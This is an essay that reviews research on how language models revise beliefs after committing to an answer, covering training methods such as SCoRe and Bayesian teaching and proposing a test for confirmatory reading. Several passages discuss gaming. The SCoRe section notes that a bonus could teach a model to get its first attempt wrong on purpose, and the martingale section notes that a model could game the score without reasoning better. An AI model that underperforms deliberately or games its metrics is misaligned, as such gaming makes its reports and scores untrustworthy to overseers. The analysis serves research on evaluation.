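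Self-review did little damage only because Gemini usually didn't act on it. Gemini's reviews mistakenly rejected 18 correct answers. It kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. A model that acted on its reviews more often would have lost more correct answers.

Repeated challenges do similar harm. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked two small, older models "Are you sure?" up to nine times. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6 to 26.8 per cent at its lowest point, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.4 to 36.4 per cent. These figures exaggerate the fall somewhat because they use the worst of nine turns. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four models on 200 reasoning and maths questions and counted justified and unjustified answer changes separately. Some models abandoned correct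 answers when challenged while others kept them, and their initial accuracy didn't explain the difference. All these tests measured accuracy or persistence, and none introduced ambiguous evidence.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses can make a person more accurate, so a user might ask a model for five estimates instead of one. Jhang (2026) tested this on six model setups in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asking for five weighted estimates in a single reply. One question was how likely a keen birdwatcher was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. A GPT-6.1 model answered 2 per cent when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

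Five guesses in one reply aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the previous ones in its context. Even if they were independent, averaging them would only reduce random error. If the model has its earlier answer in context for every guess and treats an empty report as supporting that answer by a ratio of 1.5, the average will have the same bias.

The effects varied by model. An irrelevant number in the question influenced Qwen3-8B much less when it gave five estimates instead of one, but influenced gpt-oss-120b more. Only one of the 45 tests planned in advance showed an effect clearly larger than the size Jhang had set as meaningful, and in that test the extra estimates made things worse. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, its answers were about 11 percentage points further from 100 per cent with five estimates than with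 one. Jhang tested several biases, including anchoring and hindsight, but ran each question in a separate call, so the models had no earlier answer to confirm.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning mode has better support as a remedy for persistence. It nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and contrary facts in the logic conversations. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Jhang cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. Jhang also cites a third, which found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step.

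Extended reasoning may even be harmful when the evidence is uninformative, since the newer reasoning models were especially prone to treat irrelevant findings in the clinical tests as significant. But those tests can't show whether reasoning makes a model favour its own diagnosis.

### Making an agent account for each change of belief

An application can also require a research agent to justify every change in its confidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a register that does this. The agent enters each hypothesis with a probability and a reason. To change the probability, it has to attach evidence, label it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and certify that any calculation behind it is sound. The software rejects a verdict of "supported" below a probability of 0.8 and a verdict of "refuted" above 0.2. It never deletes an entry, so a person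 can later check why each probability changed.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested a register that requires an agent to state its beliefs, using open questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. In one run with the register, an agent using GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing it and marked it as refuted. An agent with the same tools but no register spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on stating a changed belief. Part of this difference arises because the register requires the agent to state its beliefs, and the comparison covered only three runs of each agent. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't measure whether the register made the conclusions more accurate.

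The register makes confirmatory reading easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. The agent labels its own evidence and chooses its own new probability. It could label four empty results as support and raise its confidence from 0.75 to 0.94 without breaking any rule. The software also lets the agent change the probability after evidence it calls inconclusive. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted, either because the agent was right to be confident or because it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough.

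A stricter register could require the agent to record, before each test, what its hypothesis and a rival each predict. The software could then calculate the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses predicted the same reading with the same margin of error, the ratio would be 1 whatever the result, and the agent couldn't count the result as support. The model would no longer have to judge whether a result is uninformative, which models do poorly. But the calculation would depend on the agent's predictions, and Gogleva and colleagues' models had the most trouble working out what each explanation predicts.

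## Training models to revise in proportion to the evidence

Hiding answers, prompting for doubt and keeping a register all leave the model itself unchanged. Training could change how a model weighs evidence, but the trainer first has to decide what to reward. Rewarding changed answers teaches the model to yield, while rewarding unchanged ones teaches it to be stubborn.

Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.75 and then receives new evidence. The evidence supports the answer with a likelihood ratio of 9, opposes it with a ratio of 1/9, or is uninformative. The table shows which response each of three simple rules rewards, and the probability an ideal Bayesian observer would give the first answer after seeing the evidence.

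| First answer | New evidence | Rule: reward changes | Rule: reward keeping | Rule: reward a correct final answer | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | supports it | change | keep | keep | 0.96 |
| right | opposes it | change | keep | keep | 0.25 |
| right | uninformative | change | keep | keep | 0.75 |
| wrong | supports it | change | keep | change | 0.96 |
| wrong | opposes it | change | keep | change | 0.25 |
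| wrong | uninformative | change | keep | change | 0.75 |

The ideal observer doesn't know whether the first answer was right, so its probability depends only on the evidence. None of the three rules bases its reward only on the evidence. Even the third rewards a model for keeping a right answer against strong contrary evidence.

Rewarding correct final answers can still work over many cases, because the model has no information about which row a case belongs to. If its first answers are right three-quarters of the time, keeping them after an uninformative report is rewarded three times as often as changing them. But this depends on the mix of cases. If the trainer uses only conversations that began with a wrong answer, changing is always rewarded, and the model learns to drop its answer after any report. If the trainer uses equal numbers of right and wrong first answers, the model learns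 to treat every report as lowering the odds that its first answer was right from 3:1 to 1:1.

The third rule also leaves out confidence. A model that stays at 0.75 after four empty reports and one that climbs to 0.94 will both keep their answer and earn the same reward, so the rule can't discourage models from reading empty reports as confirmation. Scoring the stated probability would help a little. If such answers are right 75 per cent of the time, stating 0.75 gives an average Brier score of 0.188, while stating 0.94 gives a slightly worse 0.224.

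*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes a more elaborate reward for a related problem, in which a misleading cue pulls the model towards an answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. Correct answers always earn a reward. If the cue is wrong, the model gets a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for giving the cue's answer. It gets no bonus when the cue is right, because that would teach it to follow cues. A trainer could treat the model's own earlier answer as the cue. But the reward doesn't depend on the strength of new evidence, so training with it would teach the model to ignore its earlier answer without teaching it how much to revise in response to the evidence.

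### Copying an ideal Bayesian observer

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate an ideal observer in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights for a simulated user, who then revealed which one they preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each of the 624 simulated users had different preferences, which the model had to infer from the user's choices.

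There were so few possible users that the researchers could calculate an ideal observer's beliefs exactly. This observer recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first round. The researchers tested one of them further and found that step-by-step reasoning or 30 rounds instead of five made little difference.

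They then trained three models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, which they call *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended the ideal observer's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks the models hadn't trained on.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the observer's guesses |
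|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Online shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Online shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Online shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

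The reward table suggests why a model learns more from the observer's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. The observer's guess depends only on the evidence so far, while the right flight in the first rounds depends on preferences that the model has had no chance to learn, so much of what the model learns from the right answer is noise.

The shopping task used descriptions of real products, so the gains there are good evidence that the models learned more than a method specific to flights. The gains also carried over to 500 human users. The models trained on the observer's guesses did better than the observer itself with these users, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

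In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained models more closely. The Gemma model trained on the observer's guesses chose the same flight as the observer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on right answers. Reordering the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure, as we would expect if the models don't favour early evidence. Agreement fell, however, when three of a user's choices were random.

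The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal states, and calculated which flight those beliefs implied. For the model trained on guesses, the implied flight matched the observer's choice 86 per cent of the time, barely more often than the model's own choices did. For the model trained on right answers, it matched 78 per cent of the time, 9 points more than the model's own choices, so that model's internal states held information about the user that its choices didn't reflect. When the researchers altered the encoded beliefs, the recommendations of the model trained on guesses usually changed when they should have, while those of the model trained on right answers tracked the change little better than chance.

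Neither study tested how models read ambiguous evidence after committing to an answer. The models had committed, since their earlier recommendations stayed in the conversation, but the user always responded by revealing the right choice. Qiu and colleagues came closest when they checked whether models were sensitive to how informative each choice was. A choice between flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's price preference than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The untrained Gemma model wasn't sensitive to this difference, and the one trained on the observer's guesses was the most sensitive. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether an uninformative choice would make the model more confident in its last recommendation.

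The training examples also contained only the observer's best guess, not its probabilities, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained models favoured their chosen flight more strongly than the observer did. Models may need separate training in how far to revise. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that models guessing a coin's bias usually revised their estimates in the right direction, but smaller models often revised too little and larger ones too much.

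### Fixing wrong answers without breaking right ones

In most tasks nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would believe, but a trainer can often check whether an answer is right. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used such checks to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own maths. After the model's first attempt, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. They used the same wording whether the attempt was right or wrong, so the message gave no evidence about which it was.

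| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

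The last two columns are shares of all problems. The second and fourth rows show two ways this training can fail. A model trained only on successful corrections turned even more right answers wrong than before. Adding examples of unchanged right answers to the paired data produced a model that neither corrected wrong answers nor turned right ones wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt also failed. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone, which earns as much reward on the training problems as correcting mistakes does. SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's, so that the two attempts can come apart. The second stage trains both and adds a bonus to the second attempt:

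bonus = α × (second attempt correct − first attempt correct)

Here "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Without this bonus, the gain from the first attempt to the second was 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

The bonus could teach the model to get its first attempt wrong if training credits the total reward for both attempts to the first. With α set to 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. This doesn't seem to have happened on the maths problems, where first attempts improved. On programming problems, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's (52.4 against 53.7 per cent), but second attempts were better (64.6 against 56.7 per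 cent).

SCoRe comes fairly close to testing how a model treats uninformative evidence after committing to an answer, because the model could see its own attempt when it received an uninformative message. After training, the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.4 per cent of problems, down from 15.8 per cent, which shows that training can nearly stop a model from over-reacting to such a message. But Kumar and colleagues scored only whether the answers were right, so they could not distinguish a trained model that took the message as support for its answer from one that rechecked its work and found no error. They also gave the model no ambiguous evidence to interpret, and trained it for only one round of correction.

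Other training methods reward what a model writes about its beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) includes a comparison method in which an agent lists its beliefs before each action and labels each one with a word such as "confirmed", "probable" or "ruled out". A judge model scores whether the new list takes the latest observation into account, and the reward combines this score with checks on format and the final outcome. This would discourage an agent from overlooking a result, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from upgrading a belief from "probable" to "confirmed" after an inconclusive result, because the new list would still take that result into account. To prevent this, the judge would need to assess how far the belief should have moved.

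### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

A message from another person or model usually contains some evidence. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the debate, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on cases where resisting persuasion was right, another only on cases where accepting it was right, and a third on an equal mix.

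They then tested the models on new debates. In half of these, the model had answered correctly and then read an argument for a wrong answer, and in the other half it had answered incorrectly and then read an argument for the right one.

| Model | Training | Kept the right answer | Accepted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% |
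| Mistral-7B | resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made both models very bad at accepting corrections. It didn't even help the larger model keep right answers, perhaps because that model learned to refuse to answer in some training runs. Balanced training gave both models their best overall accuracy.

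However, an equal mix isn't neutral. The original debates had more cases where resisting was right, and the researchers discarded some of them to even out the numbers. By the earlier arithmetic, this teaches a model to switch more readily than those debates warranted. Equal numbers make sense if the other speaker is about as reliable as the model, but a model should resist more often if the other speaker is much less reliable.

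The balanced Llama model nonetheless stayed accurate when challenged with almost no new information. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent, while the balanced model's went from 73.2 to 73.4. As with SCoRe, the test scored only final answers, so it shows that the model no longer over-reacted to the challenge, but not how the model interpreted it.

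The researchers also looked at what made a trained 8-billion-parameter model switch answers. They could predict its decision 96 per cent of the time from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the proposed one. Including how confident each speaker sounded barely improved the predictions. Comparing the plausibility of the two answers is sensible, but an ideal observer would also consider how strongly the argument favours one of them. The analysis had no separate measure of an argument's strength, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to take that into account.

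### The martingale property as a training target

The martingale property can be tested without the ideal observer or known right answer that all these methods need, because it requires only that a reasoner's belief not change in a predictable direction. He et al. suggested using their Martingale Score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improved.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a version of the property, though not on that score. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers therefore added a *self-consistency loss*, a penalty that grows with the gap between the model's prediction for an early answer and its average prediction for later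 ones. Training on this loss greatly reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and Llama's accuracy stayed about the same.

The evidence that the Llama model's probabilities became more trustworthy was weaker. When the prompt included five sample answers from the model, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller on all three sets of questions than for the untrained model answering once. With one sample answer, the gap was larger on two of the three. Kim and colleagues say that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

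They gave the models no outside evidence, so they didn't test how models read ambiguous evidence after committing to an answer. Their loss also allows a model to become more confident every time it sees its own answer. The model draws each answer at random from its own predictions, so these changes can average out to zero, in which case the loss doesn't penalize them.

A model can satisfy the martingale property in even worse ways. If it never changes its beliefs, its Martingale Score is always zero. It could give a probability of 0.9 to a hundred false claims, ignore every refutation and still get this perfect score, while its Brier score would be 0.81. Opposite errors can also cancel out. A model could raise its confidence by 0.07 after every empty report and lower it by 0.07 too much after every contrary one. If both kinds of report were equally common, its average belief would show no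 predictable drift.

Training on the score could even create the entrenchment it measures. Akke and colleagues showed that noise in the measured beliefs makes an ideal observer score below zero. A model trained to bring the uncorrected score up to zero would therefore have to become slightly entrenched to offset the effect of the noise. If a judge model infers the beliefs from written reasoning, as in He and colleagues' study, the trained model could also lower its score by sounding equally sure at the start and end of its reasoning, without reasoning any better.

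The martingale property is therefore more useful as a check alongside accuracy than as a training target. To target confirmatory reading directly, developers could show a model the same ambiguous report after it has committed to A and after it has committed to B, and penalise any difference in how far the report moves its log-odds. A model that ignored all evidence would pass this test too, so the training would also have to include reports that should change the model's answer. None of the studies described here trained a model this way.

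## How to test for confirmatory reading

Developers need to measure whether a model's earlier answers affect how it reads ambiguous evidence before they can train it to read that evidence the same way regardless. Researchers mostly use four measures of how models handle new evidence. They check whether the model keeps its answer, compare its confidence with an ideal Bayesian observer's, test whether its starting belief predicts later changes in that belief (the Martingale Score of He and colleagues), or compare its accuracy on supporting and opposing evidence (the bias gap of Sadhu and colleagues). Three quite different models could get the same results on all four.

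### Three models that the existing measures can't tell apart

Suppose each model starts with a probability of 0.75 for A, answers A, and then reads an uninformative report. All three end at 0.82.

| Model | Before answering | After answering | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the report as support for whatever it answered | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gains confidence from seeing its own answer | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
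| Has a background belief that favours A and colours how it reads the report | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Only the first model shows confirmatory reading, but all three keep their answer and end 0.07 above the ideal observer. If a tester measures belief before the answer and after the report, all three models get the same positive Martingale Score over many questions. All three could also give up A when a decisive fact refutes it, so their bias gaps could all be zero.

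A tester could identify the second model by taking an extra measurement between the answer and the report. To tell the first model from the third, the tester has to change the answer to B and show the same report again, which none of the four measures requires.

### Following beliefs turn by turn

In BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues measured the beliefs of seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, after each new piece of evidence. The models estimated a coin's bias, predicted a person's film ratings, judged who was in the wrong in disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, and assessed how urgently patients needed care. The researchers measured each belief by the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. They repeated every question with the options in different positions because models can favour an option for its position.

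For the film ratings, a model had to infer which of four types a user belonged to and then predict that user's rating of another film. The researchers scored both beliefs by their distance from the ideal observer's, from 0 for a perfect match to 100. The largest Llama model was closer than the smallest on the type of user (45 against 61) but further away on the rating (53 against 28). Some distance was inevitable, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the ideal observer used the full distribution. Still, one model can apparently draw a better conclusion than another from evidence and then make a worse prediction with it. Anyone testing how models read evidence should therefore ask them about the evidence directly and not rely on the final answer.

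The experiment with forum disputes comes closest to varying the model's earlier commitment. In one condition, the model received the facts in order with neutral acknowledgements between them. In the other, a simulated user told the story and the model's replies stayed in the conversation. The models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault in the second condition. The difference was largest early on, when the facts were mostly background and open to interpretation, and it shrank in the larger models as clearer facts arrived.

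We would expect this if a model reassured the user early and then read the next ambiguous facts in line with its reassurance. But the second condition added a user as well as the model's replies, so the models may just have sided with the user. Nobody assigned the replies at random, either. To separate these explanations, a tester could keep the simulated user and replace a reassuring early reply with a critical one.

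### How far scientific evidence moves a belief

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of each change in belief. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true. One might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5.

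The researchers define the *weight of evidence* of a result as the change it causes in the model's log-odds. They measure it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. A result that multiplies the odds by 10 has a weight of 10 decibans, and the misreading by a factor of 1.5 in the earlier examples is about 1.8 decibans.

They then checked whether the models changed their odds by the right amount. When a model raises its odds on a hypothesis tenfold, the actual odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times those in cases where the model hardly moved. The slope β compares the change in the actual odds with the change in the model's odds, both in decibans, so β is 1 for a model that moves the right amount and less than 1 for one that over-reacts. Every model scored below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning mode scored 0.13, so when it raised its odds tenfold,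 the actual odds rose only by a factor of about 1.35.

Training with a reward based on the Brier score raised this model's β to 0.89, which was not clearly different from 1. Another trained version had the best Brier score (0.177) but a β of only 0.41, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee changes of the right size.

Every model's average change on inconclusive results was small. This suggests that the models don't generally read too much into weak evidence, but it is little evidence about confirmatory reading. Suppose a model committed to A raises its log-odds for A by 1.8 decibans after an empty result, and the same model committed to B lowers them by 1.8, so that the average change is zero. To find the bias, a tester has to separate the cases by commitment, which Igoe and colleagues didn't vary.

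The same problem affects a clinical study, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026). Neutral information produced no change in predicted risk over 4,545 steps, and repeating known information changed it by 0.74 percentage points on average. In the script concordance tests, by contrast, models usually treated irrelevant findings as significant. The results may differ because a model can call a finding relevant and still state the same number.

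### The wording of the question changes the score

A change from 0.75 to 0.82 is small, and the way a tester asks for confidence can easily produce a larger one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and calculated the probability of each answer, with the same wording, in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a confidence level.

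The context also changed which answers looked most reliable. The test was how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Token probability achieved 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The confidence that the models had stated in words achieved 0.702, so it looks better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and little from moving the place where the answer began.

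The context mattered much less when the models chose among lettered options, and it never changed which of the two measures ranked answers better. This is a good reason to use lettered options in a test of confirmatory reading and to word the final question identically in all conditions.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they mostly choose a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 works better. A small change in belief might therefore not change the stated number. Kumaran also found that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, so it might rise after a commitment even if the model's belief hasn't changed. If a developer doesn't release option probabilities, testers can run the question many times and count the answers. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of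 Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), this has about twice the resolution of stated confidence but costs about ten times as much.

### A test that varies the commitment

I would start the test with questions that have two possible answers, A and B, and a large set of ambiguous reports. Fresh copies of the model, with no earlier answer in their input, read each report and choose between "favours A", "favours B" and "favours neither". The tester keeps the reports that show no overall lean towards A or B, both in these readings and in their effect on the model's log-odds. Some reports will pass by luck, so the tester should repeat these readings in new runs, again with no earlier answer in the input.

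The tester then puts each remaining report into five versions of the conversation. In four of them, the earlier answer is A or B and is credited to either the model or another source. In the fifth, a neutral placeholder replaces the answer. Armstrong checked that paired conversations differed in exactly one token, and a tester should do the same for the A and B versions.

The tester records two things, in separate copies of the conversation so that one reply can't influence the other. One is what the model says the report shows. The *reading gap* is:

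reading gap = share read as favouring A after a commitment to A − share read as favouring A after a commitment to B

The other measure is how far the report moves the log-odds of A. The *belief gap* is the movement after a commitment to A minus the movement after a commitment to B. If the model misreads each report by a factor of 1.5 in favour of its commitment, the movements are +0.41 after A and −0.41 after B in natural logarithms, and the belief gap is 0.81.

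Offering a "favours neither" option will affect how models read the evidence. *MuSeToM* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether an event had changed a story character's belief. Adding an "uncertain" option reduced false reports of a change from 41.7 to 35.0 per cent, but it also reduced correct reports of a change from 76.7 to 59.2 per cent. The share of "neither" replies is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Comparing readings across conditions where the model committed to different answers is more informative, because every condition offers the same options.

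### Why the change in log-odds isn't enough

The belief gap can miss confirmatory reading altogether. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a tool or user proposes an answer to a model that already leans towards some answers. They describe the result as:

new log-odds = *w* × old log-odds + effect of the evidence

The weight *w* is 1 for an ideal Bayesian observer. In the arithmetic tests, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models partly discarded their earlier leanings whenever they received a proposal.

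Suppose something similar happens when a model reads an ambiguous report, so that its prior log-odds are multiplied by 0.6. A model at 0.75 for A would move from log-odds of 1.10 to 0.66, and a model at 0.25 would move from −1.10 to −0.66, which produces a belief gap of −0.88. If the model also misreads the report by a factor of 1.5 in favour of its commitment, the two effects nearly cancel and the measured gap is −0.07. The tester would see almost no bias, even though the model had taken every uninformative report as confirmation.

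The tester can also run a control conversation with an unrelated passage in place of the report and subtract whatever change the passage causes, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with blank advice. This control also accounts for any drift caused by the conversation itself. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) found that models became more certain of their interpretations after further dialogue, even though the evidence about the event hadn't changed. But an unrelated passage may lead a model to discard less of its earlier leaning than a relevant report would, so the tester still needs the reading gap.

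The reading gap alone isn't enough either, since a model's description of evidence may not control its answer. Kawada and Kellis found that on some logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. If a model describes an ambiguous report as favouring A but its log-odds don't change, the biased description hasn't affected its answer.

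### An illustrative result

Suppose the tester uses 200 reports. With the answer credited to the model, it reads 92 of them (46 per cent) as favouring A after a commitment to A, and 60 (30 per cent) after a commitment to B. The reading gap is 16 percentage points. If the two sets of readings are independent, the standard error is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.048

That is about 5 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 7 to 25 points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

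Because the same reports appear in both conditions, the tester can usually get a more precise estimate by comparing the model's two readings of each report. If the model reads 36 reports as favouring A only after committing to A, and 4 as favouring A only after committing to B, the gap is still 16 points but the standard error is about 3 points.

Detecting a smaller bias, like the modest one found in people, would take a much larger test. Without pairing, the tester would need about 1,600 reports to show a gap of 5 points at three standard errors.

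The three views of language models predict different patterns:

| What the model sees | Models entrench their first answer | Models over-trust their own answers and over-react to contradiction | An earlier answer is only more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer, with no report | no clear prediction | log-odds of the answer rise, mainly when the model gets the credit | any rise is the same whoever gets the credit |
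| An ambiguous report | both gaps above zero | both gaps near zero | any gap is the same whoever gets the credit |
| Decisive evidence against the answer | log-odds fall too little | log-odds fall too far | any error is the same whoever gets the credit |

A gap of 16 points would count against the second view as an account of how models read evidence, but it wouldn't decide between the other two. To decide between them, the tester has to compare the gaps when the answer is attributed to different sources. Suppose the gap is only 4 points when the answer is attributed to another source. With 200 reports, the standard error of the 12-point difference is about 7, which is too large to settle the question. With 800 reports, it would be about 3.4 and the difference would be clear. Real results may fit none of the columns, for example if a model reads ambiguous reports as confirmation and over-reacts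 to decisive ones.

### Forced answers and free ones

The tester can write the earlier answer into the transcript, choosing A or B at random, so that neither the question nor the model's own leanings can explain a difference in how it reads the evidence after each answer. However, the model may not accept an answer it would never have given, and GPT-5.4 usually didn't in Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas. If the model had already dismissed the planted answer as a mistake, finding no difference would be little evidence against confirmatory reading.

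Kim and Kang found that models stated slightly more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although nobody told them who had written either. The models may have found their own answers more plausible. A tester who compared implausible planted answers with answers the model had chosen could mistake this difference in plausibility for an effect of authorship.

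Letting the model answer freely avoids these problems but brings back Jeff Ely's problem, which is that whatever made the model choose A may also make it read the report as favouring A.

A tester can get most of the benefits of both methods by using questions on which the model is almost evenly split. If the model answers such a question many times from an identical prompt, it will say A in some runs and B in others. The model gave each answer itself, but random sampling determined which one. This works best when the model answers without reasoning first. In reasoning mode, the runs that end in A will usually contain arguments for A, which could affect how the model reads the report, so the tester would have to delete the reasoning and keep only the answer. I would run both the forced and the free versions, because a gap that appears only with forced answers may have little to do with ordinary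 use.

### Why the test needs decisive evidence

A model that ignores every report, or always replies "favours neither", will have a reading gap and a belief gap of zero. To rule this out, the tester should mix in reports that clearly favour A or B, written in the same style as the ambiguous ones. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move the log-odds by 2.2. If the model's log-odds move by only 0.2, its small belief gap on ambiguous reports is not evidence of fairness, because it barely responds even to clear reports.

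These reports have to be decisive for the model as well as for the tester, and the models that Gogleva and colleagues tested didn't always find such reports decisive. The tester should therefore show the reports to fresh copies of the model first and keep only those that the copies nearly always read correctly.

The tester can also use decisive reports to check whether the earlier answer affects the label the model gives rather than its interpretation. Suppose fresh copies correctly identify 95 per cent of the reports favouring B, but copies that have committed to A identify only 80 per cent. The commitment is then changing replies even when the evidence is clear. The model may be misreading that evidence, or it may be repeating the letter A from its earlier answer. To find out, the tester can call the options "circle" and "square" when asking about the report. If the gap on ambiguous reports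 remains, and the model still reads decisive reports correctly after either commitment, confirmatory reading is the most likely explanation.
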